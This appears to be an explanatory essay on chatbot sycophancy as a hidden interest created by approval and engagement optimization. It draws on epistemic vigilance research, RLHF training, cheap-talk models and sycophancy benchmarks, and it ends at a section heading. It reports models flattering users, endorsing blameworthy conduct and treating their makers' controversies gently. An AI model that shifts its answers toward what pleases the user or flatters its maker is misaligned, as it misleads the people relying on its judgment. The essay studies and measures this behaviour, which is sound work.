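# Approval and engagement optimization as a hidden interest of chatbots

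## Why listeners check a speaker's motives, and how chatbots are trained

Approval and engagement optimization are two ways of tuning a chatbot on its users' reactions. Approval optimization uses people's judgments of answers, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies, to train the system or to pick which version to release. Engagement optimization uses records of behaviour, such as whether people come back, how long they stay and how much they write. Both kinds of signal carry some information about quality, because people tend to like answers that work, but both can also favour answers that please without informing. The result is usually called sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what pleases the user even if the answer becomes less accurate or less independent.

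This is a version of an old problem, in which a speaker profits when others believe him. Here the chatbot is the sender, which produces a message, and its user is the receiver, who decides whether to believe it. The sender interest is whatever the sender gains from the receiver's reaction, regardless of whether the message is true.

In a hypothetical case, a woman wants to borrow £40,000 to open a shop that sells only candles in a town of 3,000 people. She asks a chatbot for its opinion of her plan. It calls the plan excellent, admires its focus and offers to help with the loan application. If a shopfitter hoping for the contract had given the same praise, she would have known to discount it. To discount the chatbot's praise, she would need to know whether it can tell a good plan from a bad one, and whether it would have praised a bad one anyway. Whether it would have done so depends on what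 its developers rewarded in training, which she can't learn from the conversation.

### Epistemic vigilance

People routinely allow for a human speaker's interests. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) is named for the mental checks by which people guard against misinformation from others. It argues that speaking and listening both take effort, so neither party would bother without some return. The listener wants true and relevant information. The speaker wants to affect the listener, and so should choose the message most likely to do that, whether or not it is true. Sometimes the two aims coincide, as when parents teach their own children. When a true message and a false one would work equally well, the speaker even has a small reason to prefer the true one, since it is easier to manage. But interests rarely match exactly, and misinformation can cancel or reverse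 what a listener gains from listening. Because people nevertheless talk constantly, *Epistemic Vigilance* infers that listeners calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average.

Some of the checks concern the source. On this account, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this particular listener. The benevolence check is the part of vigilance that tests for the second condition. Benevolence here is narrower than kindness, and a speaker can lack it through malevolence or through indifference to whether what she says is true. Indifference is the possibility to keep in mind with chatbots, because praise of the candle seller's plan can be worthless even if nobody at the company wishes her harm.

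Sperber and colleagues give the example of an informant called Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". She knows just as much about prints when she is selling, but her stake has changed, and a careful listener adjusts for it. Adjusting trust this finely to topic, audience and occasion takes mental effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker, which they form very quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, which Sperber and colleagues cite, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second and people who could look for as long as they liked made similar judgments of its trustworthiness (the correlation was .73).

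The content check compares a claim with what the listener already believes, regardless of who makes it. Understanding a sentence calls up some related beliefs anyway, so noticing contradictions takes little extra effort. To resolve a contradiction, the listener has to doubt the claim or revise the belief. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, you dismiss the report. If a man you took for 22 says he is 29, you correct your guess. When you are confident both in the speaker and in your own belief, you have to lower your confidence in one of them, which usually takes a conscious decision. A message that agrees with the beliefs it calls up requires no such adjustment.

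Checking a speaker's motives doesn't make people suspicious by temperament. "Epistemic Vigilance" describes vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself, and compares it to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another enough to pass at close quarters because everyone watches everyone else's path, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when somebody lurches.

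Researchers disagree about how much these checks protect listeners. In *The evolution of testimony*, Michaelian (2013) grants that people monitor for deception but argues that they seldom catch it. Research on lie detection has found few behavioural cues to lying, all of them weak, and he takes this as strong evidence that people do not adjust their trust to the situation and the speaker. On his view, deliberate scrutiny works well but is rare because it takes effort, and communication is reliable mostly because speakers are honest. Sperber and colleagues had already conceded that spotting lies from behaviour is hard, and had asked for research instead on how people adjust to a speaker's situation. That seems a fair reply, since the candle seller can discount what the shopfitter says without any behavioural cue, but it does not show that people make this adjustment often. If Michaelian is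 right, chatbots pose a harder problem than they would on the other view, because listeners would depend mostly on speakers' honesty and would have only a weak filter against a sender whose training favoured something else.

### What children can and cannot do

Children care about a speaker's goodwill from an early age. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested children between three and five and found that even the youngest preferred the testimony of a benevolent communicator to that of a malevolent one. Children did not understand that a known liar's statement was false until they were four. At about the same age, they began to recognise lies when they knew that the speaker intended to deceive them, and they kept getting better at this for two years. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics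 in children's selective trust* (2020), which pooled 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds, also found medium-to-large effects in favour of informants with positive social traits. Three-year-olds did not favour a knowledgeable but unpleasant informant over a pleasant, less knowledgeable one, but children aged four and older did.

Doubting the only informant available is different from choosing between two. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game by Couillard and Woodward in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls. An adult always pointed to the empty bowl. The children knew that she would keep the sticker if they lost, and the experimenter had called her "tricky". After ten rounds, with the answer revealed each time, the youngest children still had not learned to pick the other bowl.

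Even when children this age seem to distrust a speaker, they may just be interpreting the signal differently. In an experiment with 25 three- and four-year-olds (Mascaro and Sperber, 2019, *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*), a "mean" puppet always placed a paper marker on the empty box. The children chose the marked box in 62 per cent of trials at first, but in only 16 per cent by the end of the mean puppet's turn. When a "nice" puppet that wanted to help took over the marker, they still chose the marked box in only 20 per cent of trials. They had apparently concluded that the marker meant "empty", and had never stopped trusting whoever placed it.

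Children take longer to become sensitive to what a speaker stands to gain. Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman had ninety children watch helpers, who were happy to give correct advice about a hidden sticker, and tricksters, who were happy to give wrong advice. Three-year-olds tended to accept advice from both. Four-year-olds were more sceptical and could tell the two apart, but were no more likely to follow the helpers than the tricksters. Only the five-year-olds consistently preferred the helpers. According to the review of earlier work in *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, children also start to mistrust rivals in a competitive game at around five. Adults can do all this, but the candle seller's situation is harder because she has only one informant and no rival opinion to compare it with.

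A listener may also judge goodwill by manner. Landrum and colleagues, whose experiment with children was reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, warned that young children may take a person who seems nice to be trustworthy and competent even when the niceness is an act. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) found something related in a study of an AI assistant built into a platform. It divided users' trust into ability, integrity and benevolence (whether the assistant appears to have the user's interests in mind). The assistant's perceived intelligence was most strongly associated with trust in its ability (a coefficient of .65, against .36 for benevolence). Even after the researchers accounted for perceived intelligence, people who saw the assistant as more like a person credited it with more benevolence. These associations cannot show that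 a humanlike design causes the trust. They do suggest that people judge a chatbot's goodwill much as they judge a person's, partly by how it presents itself, which may have little to do with what its training rewards.

### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a large network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the candle plan, it might add another page or write a scathing comment underneath. Nobody has yet scored its output for pleasing a user.

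Next, the developer trains the base model to answer questions, using example prompts paired with good answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI described its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post published after it withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o. The post says these answers come from "humans or existing models". Where older models write the examples, the new model presumably picks up some of their tendencies.

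Then comes the reward, the number that the rest of the training tries to push up. In the classic recipe, which developers took from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a paper from OpenAI, it comes from a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict which answers people prefer. *SuperHF* (2023) sets out the usual way to train one. People compare pairs of answers, and for each pair the developer records that a labeler preferred answer *a* to answer *b*. The reward model R gives every answer a score, and training adjusts R to raise

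σ(R(*a*) − R(*b*)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that a person would prefer *a*. Equal scores give 0.5, and a two-point lead for *a* gives about 0.88. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no labeler has seen. Because it is trained on people's choices, its scores reflect truth only to the extent that truth affected those choices.

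Companies usually train a commercial assistant with more than one reward signal. OpenAI wrote that it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. It added "and so on", so the list is incomplete. OpenAI did not say how it weights each signal, which matters as much as the choice of signals because the same signals in different proportions produce a different assistant.

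The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the answer receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the reward comes from human judgments, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes a version that uses an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, with a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, that keeps the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point. Each episode ends as soon as the answer is scored, so the reward doesn't reflect what happens later, such as the candle shop closing after eighteen months.

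### Where users' reactions come in

Users' reactions can enter this process at two points, one of which is the reward. The update that OpenAI withdrew had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered such data generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but conceded that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

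User signals can also enter when a developer chooses which version to release, often from several candidate models. OpenAI described running fixed sets of test questions, having experienced staff talk to the model ("vibe checks"), and checking for safety. It then ran a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. It compared thumbs ratings, preferences when users saw two answers side by side, and "usage patterns". The ratings and preferences are approval signals. Usage patterns are an engagement signal, although OpenAI did not specify which patterns it meant. In its account, usage patterns appear only at the release stage and not among the rewards it names for training.

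Choosing between versions doesn't change the model's weights, but it can push in the same direction as training. Suppose one candidate asks the candle seller how many customers she expects in February, and another calls her plan excellent. If people like her rate the second more highly and the developer goes by the ratings, millions of people get the second, even if nobody set out to build a flatterer. The next round of changes then starts from that version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each focused on personality and helpfulness, so this kind of choice came up often.

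Conversations are also a source of training material. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of leading developers' privacy policies, found that all of them collect chat data for training by default. A developer may train on a conversation without using its rating as a reward, but giving a rating can expand the developer's permission to use the conversation. When a user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's identity before using it, according to its page *Is my data used for training*. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation behind a piece of feedback even if the user has opted out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

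## In what sense a chatbot has an interest, and from whom it is hidden

A shopfitter who praises a candle shop wants the contract. The shop's owner can decide how far to believe a chatbot's praise without settling whether the chatbot wants anything, which philosophers still dispute. A weaker sense of interest is enough for this, in which a system has an interest in an outcome if some process selected or shaped the system because it produced that outcome. For a chatbot, that outcome is the user's reaction.

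### Interest without wanting

Biologists and philosophers already talk this way about organisms. Toads with a certain inner state caught more flies, so natural selection preserved the state. On the view called teleosemantics, this history gives the state its function, whether or not the toad knows it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models, treating training as artificial selection in which a configuration of weights has the function of lowering the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights specifically to lower the loss. This difference hardly weakens the comparison, because it ties the result even more closely to the loss.

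Other papers are more cautious about which stage of training counts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says it is unclear whether pretrained models undergo the right kind of selection, and looks to RLHF, in which workers rank answers by explicit norms. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains why RLHF might matter. Pretraining rewards only probable words, but RLHF raters can reject an answer as inappropriate, so training can give the model a task that includes tracking the truth.

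A reward model's scores follow raters' choices, so a chatbot trained on those scores has an interest in approval. It has an interest in truth only to the extent that raters reject answers for being false. A separate reward for correct answers would also give it an interest in correctness.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, defined deception similarly, as systematically causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Their definition is based on regular patterns of behaviour and doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. They count sycophancy as a form of deception. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that sycophancy in AI works in a fundamentally different way from the strategic flattery that the word describes in people. The two positions are compatible. A human flatterer plans his compliments and can be blamed for them,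 but a chatbot can also lean towards what pleases the listener, perhaps without any plan.

### Who gains

The trained model has an interest only in this thin sense. The company that makes the model has an ordinary commercial interest, because it earns money from users who are satisfied or who return. A business that licenses the model for its own product may have a different commercial interest.

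Suppose a furniture shop puts a licensed chatbot on its website. The shop wants to sell sofas, preferably after a short conversation. The model's developer charges by the amount of text, so it earns more from a long one. The model's training favoured answers that people rate highly. A customer writes that she has almost decided to keep her old sofa and asks whether that is sensible. If the chatbot agrees, it may win her approval but lose the shop a sale, and the developer gets paid either way. The shop can instruct the chatbot to push harder, but that instruction works against a tendency the model acquired in training.

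The maker's interest can also diverge from the user's approval. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more gently than those of other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The xAI models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no partiality and 1 means that a model is always favourable to its own company and always unfavourable to the rest.

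One story concerned a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Claude Opus 4.7 advised against changing anything significant and suggested keeping the subscription. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was especially favourable to Anthropic, so it illustrates the tendency but doesn't show how common it is. Still, a chatbot that only sought approval would have good reason to side with an annoyed customer. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers intended the partiality, caused it by accident, or ended up with a form of misalignment that nobody chose.

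The model's tendency can also harm the company. A developer that rewards approval uses it as a stand-in for things it cares about more, such as customers who stay for years, and approval can be a poor measure of those things. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update even though the early ratings had been good.

### A sender that leans towards each listener

A small model shows what an interest in approval does to a message. It is an illustration and doesn't describe how any real chatbot computes its answers. Let *t* be the truth, *x* the user's belief and *m* the message, all between 0 and 1. The sender chooses *m* to make this sum as small as possible:

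(1 − *a*)(*m* − *t*)² + *a*(*m* − *x*)².

The first term is a penalty for straying from the truth, and the second is a penalty for straying from what the user thinks. The number *a*, also between 0 and 1, is the weight on pleasing her. Setting the derivative with respect to *m* to zero gives

*m* = (1 − *a*)*t* + *ax*.

The chatbot's message is a weighted average of the truth and the user's belief, with weight *a* on the belief. Suppose the candle shop has a 0.5 chance of lasting five years and *a* is 0.6. The owner, who puts the chance at 0.8, hears 0.68, and her brother, who puts it at 0.2, hears 0.32. Both answers are off by 0.18, in opposite directions, so their average is 0.5, the true chance.

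If users' beliefs are balanced around the truth, an auditor who checks only the average answer will find nothing wrong. If most people who ask about their own business plans are hopeful, the average answer will be too hopeful. Even then, the average will understate the problem, because errors in the answers to hopeful and gloomy users partly cancel.

Economists have used the same formula for newspapers. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assumed that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but dislike blatant slant. In their model, a single newspaper whose readers all share a belief prints a weighted average of that belief and the data, with more weight on the belief when readers care more about confirmation. When readers disagree and two papers compete for them, each paper slants towards a position more extreme than that of its most extreme reader. A conscientious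 reader can recover the facts by buying both papers, because one omits the bad news and the other omits the good. To do the same, the candle seller would need to see her brother's conversation, and she may not know he had one.

The standard model of a sender with a fixed bias comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). It describes what economists call cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the model to test language models. In its restatement, the sender observes a state ω between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to ω, and the sender wants her to choose ω + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias.

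Suppose a letting agent knows how good a shop site is on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the tenant's estimate to be 0.1 too high. If she believed his exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give him a reason to add more, so exact figures become uninformative. He can still credibly give a rough report. If every quality is equally likely and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, he can call sites below 0.3 "poor" and the rest "good", and she will estimate 0.15 or 0.65. For a site of exactly 0.3, he wants her to estimate 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he has no reason to misreport sites on either side of the boundary. If his bias is 0.25 or more, she can learn nothing from his reports.

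Sobel and Crawford showed that such messages generally become more informative as the two parties' preferences become more alike. The agent's bias makes his messages less detailed, but it doesn't mislead the tenant on average, because she knows its direction and size. The user of an approval-seeking chatbot usually knows neither, and the bias varies with her outlook, pushing her estimate up if she is hopeful and down if she is gloomy.

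A sender with no preferred option can still lean toward the one the listener already favours. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, ran a game in which an expert recommended one of two actions and earned nothing if the listener took neither. When the listener already favoured one action, experts who earned the same from both were more likely to recommend that one, even though the other was sometimes better. Listeners partly discounted the advice, but in this version they knew what the expert stood to gain.

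### When an interest is hidden

An interest is hidden if the receiver can't see it when she judges the message. She may not see that the sender gains from her reaction, or how strongly this gain has shaped the message (the size of *a* in the formula). Suppose the candle seller, who believes 0.8, hears 0.68. The true chance is 0.68 if *a* is 0, 0.5 if *a* is 0.6, and only 0.2 if *a* is 0.8. The message is the same in all three cases, but if she knew *a*, she could calculate the true chance, as long as *a* was less than 1.

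*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a suspicious user who doesn't know how sycophantic the chatbot is and has to infer it from the replies while also trying to learn the fact she asked about.

A sender with a hidden interest can mislead without lying, by leaving out some of the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine unemployment rising from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent. One newspaper reports growing fears of recession and omits the old rate, while another reports a turnaround in sight and omits the new one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world. The examples can all be valid, but the user never sees the ones that would have challenged her. The candle seller might likewise get four true stories about thriving candle shops and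 none about shops that closed.

A sender who is indifferent to truth would send the same message whatever the facts were. In the formula, this happens only when *a* is 1 and the chatbot repeats the user's own belief. When *a* is 0.6, the message still changes with the facts, so the chatbot will often be right, which makes its message harder to dismiss.

A paid recommendation involves a third party with a product to sell. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) warns that an assistant could put an advertiser ahead of the user without her knowledge. That interest is hidden as well, but a label could name the advertiser so that she knows which product to be careful about. When the chatbot praises the candle plan, there may be no advertiser to name, and the gain comes from her own pleasure at the answer.

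An interest can be more or less hidden, even among humans. A king may not know which of his courtiers' compliments are sincere, but he knows that they depend on his favour, so their interest in pleasing him isn't hidden. The case is harder with a teacher whose contract depends on student ratings. If the college keeps the teachers with the best ratings, it may end up with generous markers even if none of them marks generously on purpose. Students could work this out because they fill in the ratings themselves, but a student reading "excellent work" on her essay may not think of it. She can at least compare marks with her classmates, and if everyone got an A, she has some reason to suspect generous marking.

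If a chatbot's maker has publicly admitted that optimizing for approval or engagement affected its answers, users who have read the admission know that the interest exists. They still can't tell from a reply whether the current version has the same tendency, how strong it is, or whether it affected that answer. Users who haven't read the admission may not know about the interest at all. Users also have no second answer to compare with the first unless they ask the question again as someone with a different opinion.

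The interest can be hard for others to see as well. Finke and Casper describe the partiality they measured as undetectable through normal interactions. They could find it by comparing many answers because it ran in one known direction, towards each model's own maker. Researchers looking for a bias that shifts with the user's opinion have to vary that apparent opinion while keeping the question the same, since opposite biases can cancel out in a simple average.

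### How users explain the flattery

Some users notice when chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments that 54,014 users wrote on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. They searched with 73 keywords because many people complain about flattery without using the word "sycophancy". They then identified themes in the discussions and estimated how common each was by counting words associated with it.

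Users noticed the behaviour in several ways. Some became suspicious when the chatbot praised ordinary questions with the same superlatives every time. Others relied on what they already knew. One user, for example, gave ChatGPT startup ideas they knew were weak, and it supported all of them. Some put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or rephrased it and saw the answer change to match. Others posed as somebody else to see what the chatbot would tell a different person.

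Their explanations for the flattery differed. Many thought it was a business decision by OpenAI to keep people engaged and subscribing, and one compared it to the design of social networks. Some pointed to an old system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot), which had told GPT-4o to match the user's tone and "vibe". Others blamed training, either on human writing that favours agreeableness or with raters who reward agreement. Some held users responsible, saying that a chatbot mirrors what people bring to it and that a contradictory prompt encourages it to be a yes-man.

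Users named RLHF as the main cause in only about 0.05 per cent of the discussion, or roughly 70 of the 144,000 posts and comments if the percentage covers all of them. This is a rough estimate, and a count of the term would miss users who described the process without naming it. The general public probably mentions RLHF even less, since these users were interested enough in ChatGPT to discuss it on a forum. Noshin and colleagues give no figures for the business explanation or for self-blame.

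These explanations lead users to read replies differently. A user who suspects a plan to sell subscriptions may distrust all praise, including praise she has earned. If she blames her own prompts, she may assume that a neutral question gets a neutral answer. Each explanation is partly true, since the formula contains a weight chosen by somebody else and a belief supplied by the user. Users could also detect the flattery late and be hurt by the discovery. One user had been sure that a project would succeed, learned that others considered the flattery deliberate, and gave the project up, no longer able to tell what was real.

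### Two objections

Someone might say that only the company has interests, and that talk of the model's interest makes a machine sound as if it were scheming. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes a tuned model more soberly, as a system that in effect predicts which words that users and raters would approve of are most likely to come next. On this view, people at the company chose the training, earn the money and bear the responsibility.

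The point about responsibility seems right, and the thin definition does not move blame from the company to the model. But the definition requires only a system whose output depends on what people would approve of, and the description already includes that. If only the company's interest counted, it would be hard to describe a model that flatters users against its maker's wishes, or a furniture shop's chatbot that talks customers out of buying. A listener who considered only what the company wanted would predict the wrong answers in both cases. Anyone who dislikes the word "interest" can say "what training selected for" instead, and the candle seller still has the same reason to be careful.

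A second objection is that the interest can't be hidden when OpenAI has published its own account of the thumbs ratings, newspapers have covered the subject, and thousands of people discuss it on Reddit. The interest is less hidden from anyone who has come across this material, and for a well-informed user "hidden" may be too strong a word for its existence. But its strength is still hidden, because OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave to ratings, and the candle seller can't work out the true odds from a reply without something like that number. Published statements can also make users less wary. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, even indirectly, and a user who knows that rule may reasonably relax, yet OpenAI's models were among those that Finke and Casper found going easy on their maker.

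## Flattery, agreement and warmth told apart

A pleasing answer can do several things at once, and only some of them mislead. Suppose the candle seller writes, "I've found a shop to rent and I'm sure candles will sell here. I'm nervous about the loan, though. What do you think?" A chatbot could please her in four ways.

| What the answer does | Example | When the answer would be fair |
|---|---|---|
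| Praises the person | "You obviously have an instinct for business." | She has described something that shows it |
| Endorses the opinion | "You're right, candles will sell well in your town." | The evidence supports her forecast |
| Validates the feeling | "Anyone would be nervous before borrowing that much." | Nearly always, unless it replaces a warning she needs |
| Selects the facts that fit | "Candles keep for years, cost little to stock and sell fast before Christmas." | The answer also covers the rest of the year |

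Of the four, only the endorsement makes a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. Every statement in the selective answer may be true, so checking it line by line would reveal no mistake. The sentence about her nerves makes no claim about the shop.

In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes people who praise everything, oppose nothing and think it their duty never to cause pain. He calls them obsequious if they have no further aim, and flatterers if they do it for money or what money buys. At the other extreme is the quarrelsome person, who objects to everything. Between these extremes is a disposition that Aristotle leaves unnamed, which resembles friendship without the affection. Someone who has it prefers to please, but will cause pain when pleasing would be harmful or dishonourable.

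In conversation, a chatbot trained on ratings looks more like the obsequious person. The model gains nothing when the candle seller thanks it, and a rating has the same effect on training whether or not the user pays. The company looks more like the flatterer, because satisfied users bring in money, although it may also collect ratings just to find out which answers work. Someone who suspects a person of flattery can ask what he wants and see whether the compliments stop when the money does. The candle seller would learn little by checking a chatbot this way, because the chatbot does the pleasing and the company gets the money.

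Aristotle's categories depend on aims, which a chatbot may not have. The word "sycophancy" also implies an aim. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace it to Athenians who made false accusations for personal advantage. They found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic answers, and they suggest that studies without this measurement use a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias".

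### A definition that leaves out motive

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call an answer sycophantic only if it meets three conditions, none of which depends on the chatbot's motives. First, the user must state or imply a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of herself. Second, the answer must shift towards that cue, for instance by agreeing, praising without grounds or leaving out a correction. Third, the shift must reduce the answer's epistemic integrity, meaning its grounding in truth and evidence and its readiness to correct the user. An answer can lose integrity without stating anything false, for example by omitting relevant alternatives or sounding too certain. Politeness, warmth, empathy and genuine agreement aren't sycophantic by themselves.

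Suppose the candle seller says that a shop selling only candles will struggle in a town of 3,000, and the chatbot agrees for good reasons. The answer matches her cue but loses no integrity, so it isn't sycophantic. That seems right about the answer, but the chatbot may still be sycophantic, because it might have agreed just as readily if she had predicted success. Li and colleagues count independence among the things an answer can lose, but nobody can tell from one correct answer whether it was independent.

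Comfort after a death is harder to classify. Suppose a man writes that his mother died last week and that he should have phoned her more often. If the chatbot replies that it is sorry and that many bereaved people feel this way, it acknowledges his grief without saying anything false. If he writes that she would have lived had he taken her to a doctor sooner, the chatbot might reply that he could have done nothing, which it doesn't know. That reply contradicts his stated belief but tells him what he presumably wants to hear. The definition covers this case only if his wish for reassurance counts as the cue, which seems a sensible reading because cues can be implicit.

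Whether a chatbot's integrity is at stake when it agrees with a user depends on what she asked for as well as on the subject. When she says that she prefers lavender to vanilla and the chatbot replies that lavender is a lovely choice, there is no fact to get wrong. If she asks for a frank opinion of a candle label she has designed, the subject is still a matter of taste, but she wants a judgment that could have been unfavorable. If the chatbot admires every label, she learns nothing about hers from its praise.

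In all three cases, the deciding factor is whether integrity is lost, and someone has to judge that. Li and colleagues tested their rules on only 48 items and describe the result as preliminary evidence that annotators can apply the rules.

### Changing only the user's view

Researchers can learn more about a chatbot's independence by asking the same question several times and changing only the opinion the user expresses. If the answer shifts to match the opinion, the opinion is affecting it. This counterfactual test shows what the chatbot would have answered if the user had expressed a different opinion.

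In the weighted-average model, the test recovers *a*, the weight on pleasing the user, which can't be determined from a single reply. The beliefs of the candle seller (0.8) and her brother (0.2) differ by 0.6, and the replies they get (0.68 and 0.32) differ by 0.36, so *a* is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. Knowing *a*, one can calculate the true chance, 0.5, from either reply. Real chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers have to compare many of them.

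Some nineteen centuries ago, Plutarch proposed nearly the same test in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend. He advises a man to pretend to change his mind and to approve what he used to dislike. If the man criticises a friend, the flatterer claims to have long disliked that friend. If he later praises the same friend, the flatterer is delighted too. Plutarch wants a friend who decides for himself rather than one who nods along, because "my shadow better performs that function".

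Plutarch's flatterer remembers the earlier conversation and can invent an excuse for changing his mind, but a researcher can put each version of the question to a chatbot in a new conversation, where it has no earlier answer to explain. Plutarch also warns that a skilled flatterer mixes in a little criticism, as a cook adds a sharp sauce to rich meat. One mild reservation about the candle shop is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is being frank.

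A test that changes only the user's stated opinion misses a chatbot that praises everyone equally, such as one that tells hopeful and gloomy users alike that they have a gift for business. To catch this, a tester has to keep the opinion fixed and make the plan worse, much as the Reddit user did who gave ChatGPT startup ideas they knew were weak. Batzner and colleagues also warn that changing how the user is described in a study, for example by adding that she is a doctoral student, may lead researchers to mistake personalization for sycophancy. A doctoral student may need a different explanation from a child.

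### Two ways of measuring it

ELEPHANT, a set of tests for what its makers call social sycophancy, can assess an answer without a known fact to check it against. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. An answer can protect face by affirming the user or by avoiding any correction or imposition. The first version of the tests counted five behaviours: validating emotions, endorsing conduct, hedging, suggesting only ways to cope, and accepting the assumptions in the question. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a later version with four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral.

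Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with human answers from earlier studies. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels largely matched those of three human annotators on a sample. The models validated the user's emotions in 76 per cent of answers, compared with 22 per cent for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for people. These gaps don't establish sycophancy in Li and colleagues' sense, because a chatbot may simply be kinder than the people who answered. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human answers as correct either.

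The test of moral endorsement has a firmer standard. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and takes the top comment as the verdict. That comment is a rough guide to right and wrong, but it doesn't depend on pleasing the person who asked. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The forum said visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". On average the models cleared the user in 42 per cent of the cases where the forum had found fault.

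*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses a counterfactual test to measure how far a model's support for a claim follows the user's opinion of it, leaving aside praise and emotional support. The study used 349 claims, such as that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression scores by a stated amount. For each claim, other models wrote 32 prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced. Two judge models then rated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim, by estimating what someone with that attitude would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true. A price of 70 cents means a belief of 0.7.

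For each claim, Botas and colleagues fitted the line

logit(*c*) = α + β · logit(*v*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Here *v* is the belief in the prompt, *c* is the belief in the answer, and α allows each claim its own starting point. The score is the average slope β, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the answers don't follow the user's belief, and a score of 20 means that they move about a fifth as far as it does. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the highest score among the current flagship models, at 28. If such a model would otherwise rate a claim at 0.5, raising the user's belief from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the belief in its answer from about 0.40 to 0.60. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

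All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim. GLM-5.2 rose to 70 and Claude Fable 5 to 19. Following an instruction can be harmless, such as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues kept only prompts where the truth clearly mattered. In one, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. Similarly, a candle seller who asks for a loan application may get less resistance than one who asks whether to borrow.

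The rankings are more reliable than the scores. They changed little with different judges, but every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. The test also covers only single messages in English, and it would give an excellent score to a model that never changed its position for any user.

### When agreeing is reasonable

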